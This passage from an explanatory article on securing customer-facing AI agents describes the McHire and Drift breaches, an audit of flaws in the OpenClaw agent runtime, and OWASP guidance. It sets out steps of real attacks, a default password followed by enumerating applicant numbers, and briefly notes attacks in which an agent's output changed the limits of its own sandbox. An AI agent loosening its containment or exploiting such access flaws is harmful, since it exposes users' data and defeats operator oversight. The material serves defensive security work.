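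Such a study needs records of both blocked and successful attempts, and of the tool calls and losses that followed. Vulnerability databases mostly describe product flaws, so they cannot supply these records.

New European reporting rules will fill only part of the gap. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn their national response team within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in a product. Constantin points out that the Act governs products, not how an organisation deploys an agent. If the shop gave its assistant a database account that could read everyone's orders, the Act would probably not cover that mistake.

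### Two breaches that needed no prompt injection

Attackers may also leave prompt injection alone because they have easier options. In June 2025, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry examined McHire, a website where people applying to work at McDonald's chat with an AI recruiter made by the company Paradox.ai. They looked for prompt injection flaws first, without success. They then did the following:

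1. They found a login page for Paradox.ai's staff and guessed the username and password of an old test account. Both were "123456".
2. From that account, they opened a test application and noticed that the browser's request contained an applicant number of about 64 million.
3. They lowered the number, and the server returned another applicant's contact details and chat.

A weak password let the researchers log in, but the server should still have stopped them from reading other people's applications. It skipped the authorisation check that ASVS requires. Paradox.ai fixed the flaws after the researchers reported them.

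In the other attack, criminals stole access tokens from Drift, a chat product with AI features that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. The tokens gave access to the companies' Salesforce accounts, which held customer records. In August 2025, the criminals used them to copy data from more than 700 organisations. They then searched the data for passwords and keys, some of which customers had typed into support requests.

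The attackers did not need to manipulate the chatbot, because Salesforce accepted the tokens from anyone who had them. Narrower permissions would have reduced what the attackers could copy, and restricting the tokens to Drift's own servers would have made them harder to use elsewhere. The attackers deleted some traces of their queries, but Salesforce's logs survived and helped the affected companies investigate.

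Two cases cannot show what share of breaches have ordinary causes, and both became well known partly because of their size. But they suggest that prompt injection could become more common as operators fix simpler flaws, because attackers will have fewer easy alternatives.

### An audit of one agent program

Ordinary flaws are also prominent in the security advisories for OpenClaw, a program that runs an AI agent on its owner's computer and can use the owner's files, browser and messaging accounts. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) started with all 602 advisories that the project published between 31 January and 15 May 2026. They excluded 130 whose fixes they could not trace and 26 with no code in the languages they studied. Of the remaining 446 flaws, 12 were critical and 134 were high-severity.

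They studied the runtime, the code between the model and the computer. It assembles prompts, runs tools and checks permissions. They identified five boundaries in it, each with a check that the code should make before it lets anything through. The table gives examples of the flaws at each boundary and, where available, how many of the 446 were of that type.

| Boundary | Question for the code | Examples of flaws |
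|---|---|---|
| Text enters the prompt or memory | Is it safe to put this among trusted instructions? | A folder's name copied into the system prompt |
| Data reaches a tool that runs it | Is this argument safe to run? | Command injection (30) |
| An action reaches a file or another resource | Does it stay within its limits? | A path that leads outside the permitted folder (31); a link that does the same (15) |
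| Data leaves through the network or a log | Is this address or text safe to send? | Server-side request forgery (20); exposed information (10) |
| Somebody calls a function | May this caller use it? | Authorisation bypass (77); missing authorisation (18); missing authentication (10) |

The numbers are not totals for each boundary, because there were 84 types of flaw altogether and some can occur at more than one boundary. Authorisation bypass was easily the most common type. It and four related types, including missing authorisation and missing authentication, account for 136 of the 446 flaws, or about 30%.

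A better model would not have fixed these problems. In one case, the program wrote a Telegram address into an error message. Zhang and colleagues give this as an example of a leak that an attacker can use without putting anything in the model's prompt, so the model cannot prevent it by refusing.

They also tested whether automated tools could find such flaws in source code. They wrote new detection rules based on the 229 advisories published before April 2026, then tried them on the 217 that came later. Two widely used scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, detected 21.7% and 13.8% of the later flaws with their standard rules. With the new rules added, the scanners detected 66.8% and 75.1%. The measure is generous because it counted any warning in a file that developers later changed to fix the flaw, even if the warning was about something else.

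The new rules were much harder to use on the complete program, where each scanner produced more than 3,400 warnings. Zhang and colleagues inspected 25 warnings from each scanner and found that only three in each sample were correct, so a developer would have to read about eight warnings to find one real problem.

The scanners had particular trouble with flaws that depend on what the developers intended. An incomplete deny-list looks like a complete one unless the scanner has information about what should be on it, and even the new rules detected at most half of those flaws. Similarly, a function that returns any order by number is correct in a warehouse program but a serious flaw in the shop's chat, and a scanner can't distinguish the two cases without information about who should see each order.

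The audit applies only partly to systems open to outsiders. OpenClaw normally serves the computer's owner and runs with that person's full privileges, while the shop's assistant serves strangers and has a few narrow tools. Many of the file-related flaws would have no equivalent in the shop's assistant. The sample also covers only one project and only flaws its maintainers disclosed, so the 30% is not an estimate for AI applications in general.

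The five boundaries apply to the shop better than the numbers do, because its software also has to build prompts, run tools and check callers. Zhang and colleagues expect their categories to apply to similar agents but tested only OpenClaw. An authorisation flaw would probably be more serious at the shop, where anyone can open an account and the data belongs to other people.

### Gaps between the rules and practice

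McHire and the OpenClaw advisories both suggest that operators do not test permissions enough. The shop can test them with two accounts of its own. For each of the assistant's tools, a tester logs in to the first account and asks for something that belongs to the second. The tester should also call each tool directly, because the model may refuse a request that the tool would allow. The shop should repeat the test after each change, since a new tool or database table can bring back an old flaw.

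The requirements for logging are clearer than the evidence of how many operators meet them. OWASP's *Input threats* advises operators to record who used a model and when, along with the system's inputs, outputs and behaviour. A saved copy of Dana's chat would not be enough, because it might show the assistant's promise of a refund but not the tool call behind it. The shop should record the account, tool, arguments and result of every call, including those the tool rejected. Operators who don't keep such logs will struggle to recognise an injection, which may keep incidents out of the public record.

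Ariel Fogel, a Pillar Security researcher and OWASP contributor, believes most organisations are deploying agents "faster than they can govern them". *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports on Fogel's talk, which gave examples of failed safeguards. In some attacks, an allow-list helped the attacker because it had already approved the commands the agent needed. In others, the agent's output changed the limits of the isolated environment meant to contain it. The first failure is another reason to check a call's arguments as well as the tool's name.

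Many operators also keep rules only in prompts. The 2026 list renamed its entry on leaked system prompts to "hidden context exposure" and extended it to tool descriptions, retrieved policies and anything else the user isn't meant to see. OWASP advises developers to assume users can discover all of it. The shop can still tell its assistant the refund limit, as long as the refund tool enforces it.

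A cap of 20 messages an hour also fails to limit the shop's computing costs. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security explains that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, including repeated attempts at a failed step. Unbounded consumption, in which users or attackers run up excessive computing costs, rose from tenth to sixth on OWASP's list. Cohen recommends budgets for each user and session, limits on steps and tool calls, and an automatic stop for abnormal use.

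Some operators limit which abilities an agent can combine. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can access private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Meta's "Rule of Two", as Fogel describes it, allows an agent at most two of these in a session without human approval. Fogel considers both ideas helpful but incomplete, since researchers have shown attacks that need only two. The rule is also poorly suited to stopping a dishonest customer. If the shop's assistant reads Dana's messages and can look up orders but cannot contact anyone else, it satisfies the rule, but without an ownership check it could show her the neighbour's order.
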